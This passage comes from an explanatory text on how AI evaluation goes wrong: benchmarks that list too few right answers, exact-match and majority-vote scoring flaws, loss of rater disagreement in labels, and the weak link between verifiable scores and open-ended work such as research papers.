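### When the scoring is wrong

A model can also seem to fail because the test accepts too few answers. Chun and Russakovsky describe a widely used test in which a model must find the photograph that matches a caption. The test lists one right photograph per caption, but an earlier check found an average of 8.5. A model that returns one of the others gets no credit. Correcting the list changed the ranking of the models. The old and new rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If there were no ties, about one pair of models in four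 switched order.

The same gaps can harm training if the model is trained to treat every unlisted pair as a mismatch, because it then learns to separate captions from photographs that fit them. In one comparison that Chun and Russakovsky cite, a larger network lowered the retrieval score from 40.0 to 20.2 with ordinary training, but raised it from 40.1 to 42.1 with a method that allows for several matches.

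When a question asks for all the right options, exact match marks the whole answer wrong if one option is missing or extra. Because of this, the best model on *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, got 79.5% of single-answer questions right but only 55.0% of those with several right options. A small model named 1.8 options on average where 3.5 were right, and 81% of its choices were correct. Exact match can't distinguish such a model from one that guesses. Reporting both the share of named options that are right and the share of right options that are named shows the difference.

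Majority voting, in which a program samples several answers from a model and keeps the most common, can fail when right answers differ in form. Suppose a model gives a probability as "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" twice each, and as "1/3" four times. Six of the ten answers are right, but "1/3" wins. Converting all the answers to one form before counting solves this. It doesn't help when the question has several right answers, as when a model is asked to name a country that borders Germany. A common mistake can then get more votes than any single right answer, so the program has to check each answer separately.

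### Disagreement between labellers

When no program can check an answer, developers usually ask people to rate it and train on the average or the majority, which discards information about how the raters disagreed. If half of the raters give a joke 5 out of 5 and half give it 1, its average is 3, the same as for a joke that everyone finds mediocre. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a majority label records only that the short one is better. Training on the percentages instead preserves the 60/40 split.

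A few labels per answer can easily miss disagreement between people, so Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. Even with 25 judgements, if 60% favour one answer, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points.

They also tested how well automatic ratings matched the average human rating. The match was much weaker for answers of similar quality and for answers that people disagreed about. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because if all the answers in a group are about equally good, the differences between their average ratings are mostly chance, which no automatic rater could predict. The weaker match is still a reason not to let a reward model choose between good answers, and the same concern applies to the quality scores in Liu and colleagues'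 study.

Raters can disagree because their tastes differ, the question is unclear or they are careless. Giving the same rater the same pair again some weeks later helps to distinguish these causes. Raters who repeat their own choices but differ from one another probably have different tastes. In that case the model is missing an input, as with the guest who wanted lunch, and the developer can add the user's preference to the prompt.

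### Tasks that no program can check

A checker can make up for an unreliable model, as it can with mathematical proofs. Each Olmo 3 model, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of the school mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts. A user who could recognise a right answer would therefore do about equally well with any of them. Without a checker, the user depends on the first attempt, which was right 93% of the time for Think and 56% for the base model.

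For an essay or a research plan, the training reward comes from raters or from a model that imitates them, so the raters' disagreements and taste for typical text directly affect the result. After training, no program can pick the best of many attempts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their first open-ended test, which they plan to repeat with newer models, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

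That result means that high scores in mathematics or programming are weak evidence of how well a model does open-ended work. It doesn't show that narrowing was the cause, since a paper can also fail because of weak experiments or wrong conclusions. Someone who wants a model to draft strategy papers should have several experts judge a sample of its drafts without knowing who wrote them, and should keep each expert's verdict as well as the average. A program can check some parts of the drafts, such as whether the sums add up and the cited documents exist.
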